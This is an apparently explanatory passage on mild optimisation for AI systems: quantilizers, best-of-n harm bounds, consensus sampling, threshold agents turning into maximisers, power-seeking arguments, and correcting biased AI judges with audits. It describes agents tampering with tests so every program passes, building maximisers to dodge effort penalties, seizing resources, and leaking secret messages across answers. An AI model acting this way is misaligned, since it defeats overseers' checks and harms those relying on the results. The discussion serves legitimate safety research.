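| Accept the first above a bar that 0.1% clear | 1,000 | at most 1% | no limit |

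These limits are not far above the worst case. If the one-in-1,000 programs always get the top score, the best of 299 is one of them 26 percent of the time.

### What confidence costs

Drawing at least one proposal from the top fraction η with confidence 1 − δ takes about n = ln(1/δ)/η proposals. Keeping the best of n therefore gives a weaker limit on harm than the quantilizer does, by a factor of about ln(1/δ), which is 3 at 95 percent confidence and 6.9 at 99.9 percent. Higher confidence of getting a good program requires more proposals, which also raises the chance of getting a rare harmful one.

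A tester who knows the bar can avoid this by stopping at the first success. With the same maximum of 299 proposals, the system still finds a top-1-percent program 95 percent of the time and otherwise reports failure. But it makes only 95 proposals on average, so in this case stopping at "good enough" limits the pressure to at most 95 instead of 299, as its supporters hope.

When the bar is unknown, Gong and Sellke's two-phase procedure has much the same advantage, because it uses many programs to estimate the bar but always recommends one from the short second phase. Only programs that the system might recommend count towards the optimisation pressure, so a tester can use any number of others to estimate the bar. Running more tests on each program also raises confidence without adding pressure. The limit on harm weakens only when the tester gains confidence by considering more programs as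 candidates.

### Why the largest ratio and not an average

Researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far selection has moved a system from its base distribution. It averages ln(P/B) over the outputs the system produces after selection. For the best of n, many papers give it as ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper limit, and the true value can be far lower. In their example with two possible outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n is.

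Because KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when the kind of rare disaster an overseer worries about becomes much more likely. For example, a system might follow the base distribution 99 percent of the time and otherwise produce one disastrous output that the base distribution yields once in a trillion draws. Its KL divergence from the base distribution is about 0.22, roughly half the limit for keeping the best of three draws, but the disastrous output is ten billion times as likely.

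Wachi and colleagues use a measure in between, based on the average of the ratio P/B over the final outputs. If that average is 100 and one in 100,000 of the base outputs is harmful, their theorem limits the share of harmful final outputs to about 3 percent, whereas a largest ratio of 100 would limit it to 0.1 percent. The measures belong to one family, the Rényi divergences, which give more weight to the largest ratios as their order, α, increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives an upper limit on the divergence for the best of n at every order. As α grows, this limit approaches ln n, the logarithm of the n-fold ratio.

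### Proposals that are already optimised

The limit b·E[N] is useful only if b is small and the same for every proposal. This means the proposals must be independent draws from a source the overseer has reason to trust.

Suppose the AI system privately writes a million drafts, tries each one on its own guess at the tests, and submits the best. The tester sees only that proposal and accepts it, so N is 1 however much the system optimised beforehand. The inequality still holds, but b is now the probability that a *submission* is bad, which could be close to 1 even if only one draft in 100,000 is bad. A model that plans at length or revises its work before answering can optimise in this way within one response. Training can have the same effect, because training a model to score well on similar tests changes what it proposes.

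Feeding back the scores causes a related problem. If the system learns from each result, b changes, and the limit becomes the expected sum of the changing probabilities. Suppose a system starts with a one-in-100,000 chance of cheating, and that chance doubles after every proposal. By its 17th proposal it is more likely than not to cheat, although 17 times the original chance is below 0.02 percent. Wachi and colleagues restrict their results to independent draws for this reason, which excludes tree search and other methods that build an answer step by step.

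The overseer can deal with feedback by having the system generate each proposal in a new session, with the same prompt and no access to earlier scores. This makes the draws independent, but it does not limit optimisation within a single draw.

One reply is to treat the whole system, including its planning, as the base distribution and estimate how often its unselected outputs are harmful. The mathematics then works as before, but it takes about 300,000 audits that all find no harm to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one output in 100,000 is harmful. The auditors must also be able to recognise the harm. The overseer could also take proposals from a simpler model that imitates people, as in MIRI's example of a base distribution. Such a model is easier to trust, but it may hardly ever propose anything outstanding.

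Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, offer a way to manage without knowing which source is trustworthy. Their algorithm uses k models, of which the user believes at least s to be safe:

1. Pick one of the models at random and let it generate an output.
2. Ask every model how probable that output was.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest answers divided by the average of all k.
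4. If the algorithm has accepted nothing after R rounds, give no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If a malicious model produces some output 30 percent of the time, and the other two would each produce it once in a billion, the algorithm accepts it with probability one in 100 million. The algorithm nearly always accepts an output that all three models are about equally likely to produce. The risk of a harmful answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however the other models behave. With ten rounds and two models that each cause harm once in 100,000 outputs, the risk is at most one in 10,000.

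However, the algorithm often gives no answer when the safe models disagree, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may have very little overlap. The method also needs the probability of each complete output, which a model that reasons before it answers can't easily supply because many chains of reasoning lead to the same answer. Another possibility is to refuse outputs that are much more probable under the optimised system than under a trusted one, with the limit calibrated from data.

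An output can also be a plan to hand the job to a more powerful optimiser. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the reference pages of the LessWrong forum, notes that a threshold for expected results doesn't exclude such plans, since building a maximiser may well meet it. A quantilizer offers some protection. If the base distribution produces such plans once in a million draws, picking from the top 1 percent yields one at most once in 10,000. This protection again depends on the base distribution, and it disappears if the proposer already tends to delegate.

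### Harms that are common to begin with

A quantilizer can't make a harm rarer than it was in the base distribution, except by luck. If one program in 1,000 cheats and the tester accepts only the top 0.1 percent, every program in that group could be a cheat. This is quite plausible when the tester requires a perfect score. If all the cheats score perfectly and only one program in 100,000 does so honestly, a quantilizer that picks among the perfect scorers will pick a cheat about 99 percent of the time.

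Whether choosing at random protects against a faulty reward depends on what counts as a proposal. Everitt and colleagues considered letting the robot pick at random among whole plans of action instead of situations. If many plans lead to the shower and back, most high-scoring plans collect their reward from the same faulty sensor reading, so choosing among them at random gives no protection. Their solution is to pick among plans that get their reward from different places. They say the general version is impractical because it requires estimating the value of every possible plan.

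One remedy is to screen the proposals first. If 1 percent of programs cheat and a filter removes 99 percent of the cheating programs without rejecting any honest ones, about one in 10,000 of the remaining programs cheats. Picking from the top 1 percent of the remaining programs then gives a cheating program at most about 1 percent of the time. Without the filter, that chance could be as high as 100 percent. Wachi and colleagues call the harm that gets past the filter "contamination" and its later increase through selection "amplification". Limiting selection pressure restrains only amplification, so the tester still needs a filter that catches most of the harm.

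The other remedy is to use a larger top fraction. Carey shows how to choose the fraction, η. If the hidden cost averages k under the base distribution, a quantilizer's true value is guaranteed to be at least its average score minus k/η. For example, if k is 0.001 and the average score is 0.80 for all programs, 0.88 for the top 10 percent and 0.92 for the top 1 percent, the guaranteed values are 0.799, 0.87 and 0.82. The top 10 percent is then the best choice of the three. If the scores hardly vary, the best choice is to take a proposal at random.

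All of this assumes that the hidden effects are harmful. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. A person's everyday choices may have large effects, good and bad, that roughly cancel out over time. A quantilizer could multiply the bad ones by up to 1/η without keeping the good ones. Carey concludes that if hidden effects can be good or bad without limit, only an agent that copies the base distribution exactly has any guarantee. Running a company might have large hidden effects of both kinds, but writing a date converter probably doesn't, since its main hidden effects are ways for the program to fail.

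### Many small choices

Pressures multiply when a system makes several selections in a row. Suppose it writes a program in five stages, and at each stage generates ten continuations and keeps the best. The pressure on the finished program can reach 10⁵, even though the system generated only 50 continuations. Suppose also that a cheating program needs a particular one-in-ten choice at every stage, so it occurs once in 100,000 programs without selection. If that choice always scores highest, the system produces the cheating program about 12 percent of the time. Generating 50 complete programs and keeping the best would produce it at most 0.05 percent of the time.

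One remedy is to select only once, among complete programs or plans, but this gives up some quality. Suppose a system picks two numbers between 0 and 1, every pair is equally likely under the base distribution, and the score is their sum. If the system picks each number from its own top eighth, the average score is about 1.88 and the pressure is 64. If it picks the pair from the top eighth of all pairs, the pressure is only 8, but the average score falls to about 1.67.

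Selecting the whole sequence at once is also impractical for a system that answers requests for years. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. If each harmful output does its damage separately, the total damage is the sum of the separate damages. A system that supplies 1,000 programs, each with at most a 0.1 percent chance of cheating, supplies at most one cheating program on average. The multiplied pressure matters for harms that arise only from a combination of outputs, such as a secret message spread over many answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a single answer with their guarantee can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information, which is 6.7 bits when R is 100. That is harmless in one answer, but 1,000 answers could leak more than 800 characters of text.

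*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilizers to long sequences of decisions and shows that a computer can find the best policy of this kind about as easily as an ordinary optimal policy. The method generalises repeated quantilization under the assumption that the harm from each choice is independent of the others. An overseer can reasonably assume this independence for 1,000 unrelated date converters, but it is much harder to justify for 1,000 steps of one plan, because later steps build on earlier ones.

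## Why an agent that seeks confidence may never stop

Up to now a person has chosen the rule that ends the testing. An AI agent with a goal may make that decision itself. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) draws the contrast this way: a process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal, and deciding when to stop is one of the ways in which it allocates limited resources to that goal. Whether it ever stops depends on how its designers wrote the goal. Three designs sound alike but behave very differently:

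- A halting procedure tests until the evidence supports a confidence of 1 − δ, issues its certificate and does nothing more.
- A probability maximiser always takes the action that makes success most likely.
- A threshold agent accepts any plan whose probability of success is at least, say, 0.95.

### The argument from residual doubt

*Mild optimization* uses the example of a powerful AI agent told to paint one car pink. Its score is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds nothing, so we might expect the agent to paint one car and stop. A probability maximiser might not, for the following reasons:

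1. Some doubt always remains. The camera may be faulty or the paint the wrong shade, and no finite amount of evidence brings the probability of success to exactly 1.
2. Some available action always reduces the doubt, such as another inspection, a second coat, or a second car in case the first doesn't count.
3. The agent loses nothing it values by taking that action.
4. The agent prefers a higher probability of success, however small the difference. It ranks 0.9999 above 0.999, and 0.99999 above both.

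If all four premises hold, stopping is never the best action. According to the same entry, such an agent would use up all the energy in the universe if every prospect open to it had a better alternative that took one more erg, a tiny unit of energy. The agent's best plan would be to turn all reachable matter into pink cars if doing so made it even slightly more likely that one car is pink.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the same point about paperclips in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 12* summarizes it, an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips, and which has apparently made them, always gains more by becoming surer of the count than by doing nothing. Each recount adds less than the last, but the agent still has a reason to continue because it gains nothing by stopping.

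The first premise is hard to deny for anything that learns about the world through sensors, but the second is less secure, since some further steps lower the probability of success. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) explains that free information never narrows an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. But information is almost never free. An inspection takes time and might scratch the paint, and an agent that seizes a factory to make more paint may provoke people into shutting it down.

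The third premise is the most doubtful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help a person achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that the person would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught. People also value fairness and the welfare of others. Thorstad is arguing against the broader claim that AI agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but the objection applies here too. The pink-car agent is relentless because it values only one thing. An agent with several values might stop when another check would set back its other goals more than the added confidence is worth.

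Thorstad also told the language model GPT-4o to suppose its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said no, citing the harm. This is weak evidence about agents, because a model's answer in a conversation may not match what it does during a long task, and nobody had trained GPT-4o to pursue that one aim.

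The fourth premise is simply what it means to maximise a probability. Halting procedures and threshold agents both drop it.

### What a threshold lets through

A threshold agent that needs only a 0.95 chance of success can paint the car, check it once and stop. But the rule doesn't require it to choose such a mild plan, because an extreme plan with a 0.99999999 chance of success also meets the threshold.

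*General agents contain world models* (2025) formally defines a bounded agent as one with a failure rate of at most δ relative to an optimal agent, which maximises the probability of achieving each goal. This definition also sets a minimum level of competence but no maximum, so the optimal agent qualifies as a bounded agent for every δ.

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a threshold agent may turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose the agent's target is an expected total of at least nine paperclips, which a 90 percent chance of ten would provide, and it has found a complicated strategy that achieves this. It could instead rewrite itself as a paperclip maximiser. The maximiser could use the same strategy or a better one, so rewriting would also meet the target, and it may be easier if the agent can edit its own code. An agent that can't edit itself could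 build a separate maximiser.

Readers of the post asked why an agent that had already met its target would become a maximiser. Armstrong replied that it might not, but that an agent still short of its target could meet it by becoming a maximiser and might not otherwise. Another reader gave an example. Sally, who wants an expected nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she turns down the nine. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine is good enough, so her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. As a maximiser she would hold out for ten and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9. She can therefore reach her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

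Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. But she would have to choose the maximiser's strategy. Her willingness to settle for less matters only when several strategies reach the target.

These cases concern reflective stability. An agent is reflectively stable if it approves only of successors that make decisions the way it does. *Mild optimization* describes threshold agents as reflectively consistent, because they are content to build another threshold agent, but not stable, because they may be equally content to build a maximiser. Armstrong's later post *not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017) says they are not even consistent, because in some situations they prefer to become maximisers.

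Armstrong's argument shows that a threshold agent would accept a plan to build a maximiser, but whether it chooses that plan depends on how it searches. If it draws plans at random from those that people would propose, it is a quantilizer and will rarely choose such a plan. If it tries the easiest plans first, it may find this one early. Armstrong's conclusion that we should assume threshold agents are as likely as maximisers to be dangerous is therefore stronger than the argument supports.

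An agent that settles for less than the maximum may still tend to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show this tendency in many kinds of decision-maker, including some that don't maximise anything. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can die at once, reach a cherry or reach an apple. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser chooses death in two of the six possible orders. A threshold agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 finds death acceptable in four of the orders and chooses it half the time in those. Averaged over the six orders, both agents survive two times in three.

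*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends this kind of result to quantilizers. The theorems are based on counting possible goals and don't show which goals training will produce. Thorstad argues that they fall well short of showing that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree.

### What changes when the agent controls the test

Neither argument applies to a bandit procedure such as LUCB or Track-and-Stop. More tests would reduce the doubt that remains when it stops, but nothing in the procedure rewards a confidence of 0.9999 over 0.95. It also can't build a maximiser, because it can only test a candidate or stop. (It may still run forever if two candidates tie for best and the tolerance is zero.) Its safety therefore depends on outside restrictions, since someone else chose δ, wrote the tests and supplied the computers, whereas an agent might control all three.

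The earlier program has a true pass rate of 0.80, and the bar is 0.70. If its observed pass rate matches the true one, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error probability at δ after 50·ln(1/δ) tests, which is about 150 tests for δ = 0.05, 345 for 0.001 and 460 for 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in δ takes about 115 more tests, no matter how small δ already is. An agent that could choose δ and aimed only to be right would keep reducing it forever. An agent rewarded for producing certificates quickly would instead choose a large δ.

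Now suppose that each test costs the agent a fraction c of what a correct certificate is worth. As a rough model, treat δ as the chance that the certificate is wrong. After m tests the agent's expected loss is

$$e^{-m/50} + c\,m,$$

which is smallest when δ = 50c. If c is one millionth, the agent runs 495 tests, reaches a δ of 0.00005 and stops. Even a tiny cost per test is enough to make it stop, because the third premise no longer holds.

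The same formula also limits how much the agent would pay for more testing capacity. Its total loss at the best stopping point is about 0.00055, so even unlimited free testing would be worth only 0.055 percent of the value of a correct certificate. This limit assumes the agent pays for everything it uses. If it can run tests on other people's computers at no cost to itself, more capacity is always worth having.

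The agent has an even stronger incentive to alter the tests. If it can edit them so that every program passes, the observed pass rate becomes 1, which is 0.30 above the bar, and a 95 percent certificate needs only 17 tests instead of 150. A probability maximiser would favour tampering if "success" means a recorded pass, and a threshold agent would accept it. Penalising the agent for each test it runs strengthens the incentive, because tampering reduces the number of tests it needs. An agent that cared about how well the program works in use would gain nothing by tampering, but that goal is much harder to specify than a count of recorded passes.

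### Charging for effort

Linda Linsefors proposed a penalty on time in 2019. The calculation above shows why such a penalty can work, but also that it has to cover all the effort an agent causes, including that of other systems. *Mild optimization* gives the example of a clever person who wants to avoid hard work and eventually builds an AI to do it, because that is easier. An agent penalised only for its own effort has the same reason to do little work itself and build a system that optimises as hard as it can.

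An agent penalised for side effects may also try as hard as possible to push them to zero, and in doing so find any flaw in how the designers measured them. The entry therefore recommends combining mild optimisation with a limit on side effects, so that the agent keeps them fairly low and then stops trying to reduce them.

A fixed limit on energy or computing time avoids the need to set a penalty for using them. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one reader suggested such limits, and another replied that Bostrom had considered very similar ideas and still expected an AI to be extremely difficult to constrain. The summary mentions short time horizons and goals that need few resources, both of which make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

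### Aiming for a range

Another repair is to put an upper limit on success as well. If the goal is a probability between 0.95 and 0.97, then 0.9999 is outside the target, and the agent has no reason to keep checking the car. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, develop agents of this kind, which they call aspiration-based. When the goal involves a single quantity, their algorithm works roughly as follows:

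1. For every situation that could arise, calculate the highest and lowest expected totals that any plan could achieve from there.
2. Choose a possible action by any method, including at random.
3. If this action would take the expected total outside the target range, choose a second action that pulls it the other way, and randomise between the two so that the average stays inside.
4. After seeing what happens, set a new target range for the new situation, such that the average over everything that could have happened still lies within the old one. Then repeat.

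If the target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct, the expected total will fall within the range. The method also handles several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might ask for ten pieces of fruit at no more than €1 each, and a safety instruction might require the probability of one event to be at least α and that of another to be at most β. Even an agent that starts with only a minimum may acquire upper limits in later steps, so it avoids maximising in more situations than a threshold agent does.

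The guarantee covers only the average probability of success, though, and capping that average doesn't limit side effects. Suppose the only plans available succeed with probability 0.90 and 0.9999, and the second involves seizing a paint factory. An agent that chooses randomly between them to keep its overall probability of success between 0.95 and 0.97 must choose the second at least half the time.

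Dima and colleagues therefore use the freedom in step 2 to favour safer actions. The agent can choose at random among adequate actions, stay close to what people usually do, or avoid situations in which it could throw its surroundings into disorder. They advise against taking any of these criteria to an extreme, because that would bring back the problems of maximising. The criteria are heuristics with no proof of safety.

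The algorithm also needs a finite model of the world with known probabilities, in which no situation recurs. Nobody has such a model for an agent that can write software and hire people. If the model fails to predict what a maximiser would do, the range can't rule out building one. Dima and colleagues suggest learning the necessary quantities from experience, and report encouraging preliminary results for only one of them.

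Jobst Heitzig, one of the four researchers, has since worked on a different approach. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) have the agent "softly" maximise a measure of people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. They cautiously suggest that this may be safer than maximising a direct measure of utility.

Quantilizers come closer to reflective stability than threshold agents do. They spread their choices over a top fraction of outcomes, whereas a maximiser would steer towards one, so they are less willing than threshold agents to replace themselves with a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points to a weakness besides the difficulty of finding a trustworthy base distribution. Whoever sets the top fraction can keep shrinking it, which appears to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, possibly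 without warning.

### Is limited optimisation worth its cost?

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers threshold agents and quantilizers as protection against systems that exploit flaws in their rewards. It accepts the intuition that finding an exploit takes more optimisation than finding the intended behaviour. But it doesn't expect the benefits of limiting optimisation to justify the drawbacks, because the limits restrict all of an agent's planning and action, including the harmless parts.

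The company sees more promise in limiting what the agent optimises for. One option is to train it to do well even if an adversary chose the circumstances, which discourages overconfidence. Another is to shorten the period over which training rewards results. Suppose an agent writes tests and then writes code to pass them. If training rewards the whole sequence, the agent can learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. If an overseer instead rewards the tests for looking useful, and no later result affects that reward, the agent has much less reason to weaken them. The report describes experiments by Farquhar and colleagues in which this prevented the cheating. Shortening the period removes part of the agent's incentive to alter the test, an incentive that an effort penalty can strengthen.

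Supporters of mild optimisation see it as one safeguard among several. According to *Mild optimization*, very strong optimisation puts stress on every weakness in a system, so weaker optimisation makes a flaw elsewhere less likely to be disastrous. Dima and colleagues add that giving up maximisation leaves many acceptable actions, so designers can select among them for safety.

Google DeepMind's judgement is an expectation and has not been measured. The report says that most of these methods, apart from short-horizon training with an overseer's approval, are untested in frontier systems, and it calls for experiments on how much they reduce performance. The reduction probably depends on the task. Wan and colleagues' stopping rule for language models lost little quality on general instructions, where good responses are common. But if only one plan in a million is good enough, a quantilizer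 that samples from the top 1 percent will almost always miss it.

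## When the score is biased: what can still be certified

A certificate is a statement about the score the tester recorded. Checking whether a program did its job can be slow or expensive, so testers often record a proxy score in place of the outcome people care about. A common proxy is the verdict of a second language model, called a judge, which reads each output and marks it right or wrong.

Suppose program A converts 80 percent of dates correctly and prints them plainly. Program B converts only 70 percent correctly but adds a confident explanation to each date, and the judge tends to pass explained answers. The judge passes 75 percent of A's outputs and 85 percent of B's. After 20 tests of each program, B has the higher score roughly 70 percent of the time. This rises to about 95 percent after 100 tests and to more than 99.9 percent after 400. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the naive method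 would run 3,506 tests of each program and then almost certainly certify B as within 0.05 of the best. That is true of the judge's scores, but B's actual accuracy is 0.10 lower than A's.

If the judge overrated both programs by the same amount, the error would cancel out. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bias can differ between candidates, for example when a judge prefers long answers or cautious wording. Collecting more scores then only increases confidence in the wrong choice.

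### Why more proxy scores can't help

Ao and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find the best candidate from proxy scores alone if the bias could be anything. Their proof compares two worlds. In both, each of two candidates gets a proxy score of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In world 1, the first candidate's true result is 1 when its proxy score is 1 and 0.2 when its proxy score is 0, so its true value is 0.6. The second candidate's true results are 0.8 and 0, so its true value is 0.4. In world 2, the candidates swap true results, so the second is better.

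If a method never audits, its coin flips have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so it recommends the first candidate with the same probability, r, in each. It is wrong with probability 1 − r in world 1 and r in world 2, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more. This is true however the method chooses what to test and when to stop. No number of tests can tell the two worlds apart, unlike in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's coin-swapping argument, where the results differed slightly between worlds and enough tests could distinguish them.

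The same problem arises with the date converters. The judge's pass rates of 75 and 85 percent are consistent with the case described above, but also with one where the judge is always right and B is better. A tester who follows the judge will almost always be wrong in the first case and almost always right in the second.

### Auditing only the suspicious cases

The tester needs audits to tell the two worlds apart. An audit is a check that reveals the outcome people care about for one case. For the date converters, a person could compare the output with the correct date. Ao and colleagues suggest typical costs of $0.01 for a judge's score and $0.20 for an audit, so the tester will want to audit sparingly.

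The tester can save money by concentrating audits on outputs that look suspicious. Suppose the tester runs each program on 1,000 dates, then audits every output the judge failed and a random tenth of those it passed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the results match the expected proportions exactly.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the judge passed | 750 | 850 |
| Audits of passed outputs | 75, of which 3 were wrong | 85, of which 17 were wrong |
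| Outputs the judge failed | 250 | 150 |
| Audits of failed outputs | 250, of which 80 were right | 150, of which 20 were right |
| Share of audited outputs that were right | 47% | 37% |
| True pass rate | 80% | 70% |

Both averages are about 33 points too low, because the audits include far too many of the outputs that the judge failed. Auditing a million outputs in the same way would give the same percentages.

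The averages put the programs in the right order here, but the second half of the theorem from Ao and colleagues shows that they can also get the order wrong. In their example, proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tester audits every case that scores above 0.5 and a small random share of the rest, say, one in ten. The first candidate's true result always equals its proxy score, so its true value is 0.5. The second candidate's true result is 1 on every low-scoring case and 1 minus the proxy score on every high-scoring case, so its true value is 0.625. The averages of the audits approach 0.70 for the first candidate and 0.32 for the second, so with enough audits the tester always picks the first candidate, even though it is worse.

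### Correcting the judge's scores

The repair starts from a simple identity: a candidate's true value equals its average proxy score plus the average gap between the true result and the proxy score. The judge supplies the first part cheaply, and the audits only have to estimate the second:

1. Score every case with the judge.
2. After seeing each score, choose a probability of auditing that case. It must be above zero. Record it, then decide at random whether to audit.
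3. For each audited case, subtract the judge's score from the true result and divide the difference by the audit probability. Count unaudited cases as zero.
4. Average these numbers over all cases, audited or not, and add the result to the average proxy score.

With F for the judge's score, Y for the true result, π for the audit probability and A equal to 1 for audited cases and 0 for the rest, the estimate after N cases is

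$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left[F_s + \frac{A_s}{\pi_s}\,(Y_s - F_s)\right].$$

This is called inverse-probability weighting. An audited output that had a one-in-ten chance of being audited represents ten outputs like it. For program A, the 80 correct outputs that the judge failed count +1 each, and the three wrong outputs that it passed count −10 each. The correction is (80 − 30)/1,000 = +0.05, which raises A's score from 0.75 to 0.80. For B, the correction is (20 − 170)/1,000 = −0.15, which lowers its score from 0.85 to 0.70. Both corrected scores equal the true pass rates.

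The method doesn't require the judge to be accurate, but the recorded audit probabilities must be correct. If the tester never audits some kind of case, the gap for those cases remains unknown. If auditors skip the hardest cases without recording it, the real audit probabilities differ from the recorded ones, and the bias returns.

PP-LUCB, from Ao and colleagues, puts a confidence sequence around each corrected estimate. It works much like LUCB with a tolerance of zero, stopping only when the leader's interval lies entirely above every rival's. Outstanding audits widen the interval because their results could be anything. With a minimum audit probability of 0.1, ten outstanding audits after 1,000 cases add 0.10 to the margin.

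### How many audits a certificate takes

The weights make the estimates noisier. In the example, a single case can contribute anything from −9 to 1, a range ten times as wide as that of an ordinary pass-or-fail result. A confidence sequence that relies only on this range is therefore about ten times as wide for the same number of cases. To separate 0.80 from 0.70, each program's margin has to fall below 0.05. By the simple formula given earlier, a tester who audited every output would need about 1,900 cases per program, or roughly 3,700 audits in all. With selective auditing, which is meant to save audits, the tester would need about 200,000 cases per program and 112,000 audits in all, 30 times as many.

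PP-LUCB's intervals also depend on the range. In the November 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues ran it 1,000 times on four candidates with a minimum audit probability of 0.05. No run could stop within 2,000 rounds, and by then the intervals were still 11 wide on average, for values on a scale from 0 to 1. Every interval contained the true value, so the guarantee held, but the intervals were too wide to support a decision. Even so, the leader's average shortfall from the best candidate fell from 0.069 after 100 rounds to 0.013 after 2,000. Intervals that adapt to the observed variation would be much narrower, because contributions as extreme as −9 are rare.

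Choosing the right cases to audit also helps. In a March 2026 version of the paper, Ao and colleagues show that for a fixed number of audits, the random error is smallest when each kind of case is audited with probability proportional to its typical gap (the square root of the average squared gap). In the date example, many of the judge's errors are among the B outputs it passed, which look the least suspicious. The rule would audit about 34 percent of these outputs instead of 10 percent. With the same 560 audits, this would cut the typical random error in the comparison between A and B from 0.047 to 0.032.

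A tester doesn't know the typical gaps in advance but can estimate them from earlier audits. In simulations with four candidates, Ao and colleagues counted a judge's score as one unit of cost and an audit as 20. Targeting the audits in this way reduced the average total from 1,552 units to 809, with similar accuracy. In a separate comparison, a tester who did no audits never picked the right candidate, while auditing every case gave the right answer but took 10,500 units.

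Results on real tasks varied with how close the candidates were:

| Task | Audit rate | Runs that chose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning priorities to support tickets, 3 candidates | 10% | 40 of 40 |
| Designing a support queue, 6 candidates | 6% | 75 of 100 |
| Designing a support queue, 6 candidates | 50% | 85 of 100 |
| Finding the best of 6 chatbots from pairwise comparisons | varied | 32% of 40 runs |

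In the ticket task, the best candidate led by 0.17. In the queue task, two designs tied for best, and either counted as correct. The next design was only about 0.015 behind. On the chatbots, random guessing would have been right 17 percent of the time.

These success rates measure how often the final choice was correct, and that choice may not have come with a certificate. In the ticket task, each run had at most 200 evaluations. Even with 200, the formula that Ao and colleagues prove gives a margin above 3 at a 10 percent audit rate, so the proven intervals can't have separated the candidates. The 40 correct choices are good evidence that corrected estimates can rank candidates well with few audits, but a tester who needed the proven guarantee would have had to keep testing.

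### Using one audit for several candidates

An audit is more useful when one correct answer can be used to check several candidates. The November version from Ao and colleagues tests two language models, Fable and Astra, each with two prompts, on sorting 385 bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Once a person supplies the correct category for a question, all four answers can be checked against it.

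All four gave the same answer to 338 of the questions. They are either all right or all wrong on each of these, so auditing those questions can't affect the comparison. To certify a choice within 0.01 of the best, with δ at 0.05, a tester who audited questions at random needed 222 audits on average. A tester who audited only the 47 disagreements needed 28, and one who also used earlier audits to decide which disagreements to check next needed 24. Every run ended with a good enough choice.

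These savings don't depend on how accurate the models are, but they apply only to a near-best certificate. If all four models made the same mistake on 100 questions, the comparison wouldn't reveal it. Certifying that the chosen model meets a fixed threshold would require auditing the unanimous answers too.

Assuming more about the data can also reduce the number of audits needed, but it carries the risk described earlier for model-based certificates. One method proposed by Ao and colleagues requires a list of every possible probability model of the results. When they shifted the true probabilities by 0.025 from those in the list, without changing any candidate's true value, the method chose wrongly in 433 of 1,000 runs. Another method, which needs no such list and audits every case, chose wrongly once in 90,000 runs over a wide range of conditions, but its average cost was about 221,000 units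 when an audit cost ten.

### What a better judge buys

A better judge reduces the number of audits needed, even if its average scores are badly wrong. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy*, published in July, study tests that each return both a real result, X, and a proxy score, F, for the same case. The tester has already run the proxy many times and knows its long-run average, m. If a batch of cases has proxy scores above m, it was probably an easy batch, and the real results probably flatter the candidate. The tester therefore replaces each real result with

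$$X - \beta\,(F - m).$$

The subtracted term averages zero however biased the proxy is, so the adjustment adds no bias to the estimate. If X and F both have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the adjusted result has variance 1 + β² − 2ρβ. This is smallest when β = ρ, where it equals 1 − ρ², and the number of real results needed is multiplied by the same factor. A correlation of 0.8 reduces that number to 36 percent of what it would be without the adjustment, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 19 percent.

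The tester has to learn ρ from the same real results, and overestimating it would lead to stopping too soon. PROBE, the algorithm from Ma and colleagues, therefore uses a cautious upper limit on the remaining variance. In a simulation with eight candidates, the average proxy scores ranked them in the reverse of their true order, but PROBE still needed fewer real results than a method without the proxy once the correlation reached about 0.4. With a useless proxy it needed more, because it had to use real results to learn that ρ was zero. In a replay of car-loan pricing data, proxies cut the number of real results needed by up to 61 percent. The guarantee assumes that results follow a bell curve, and every test still has to include a real result.

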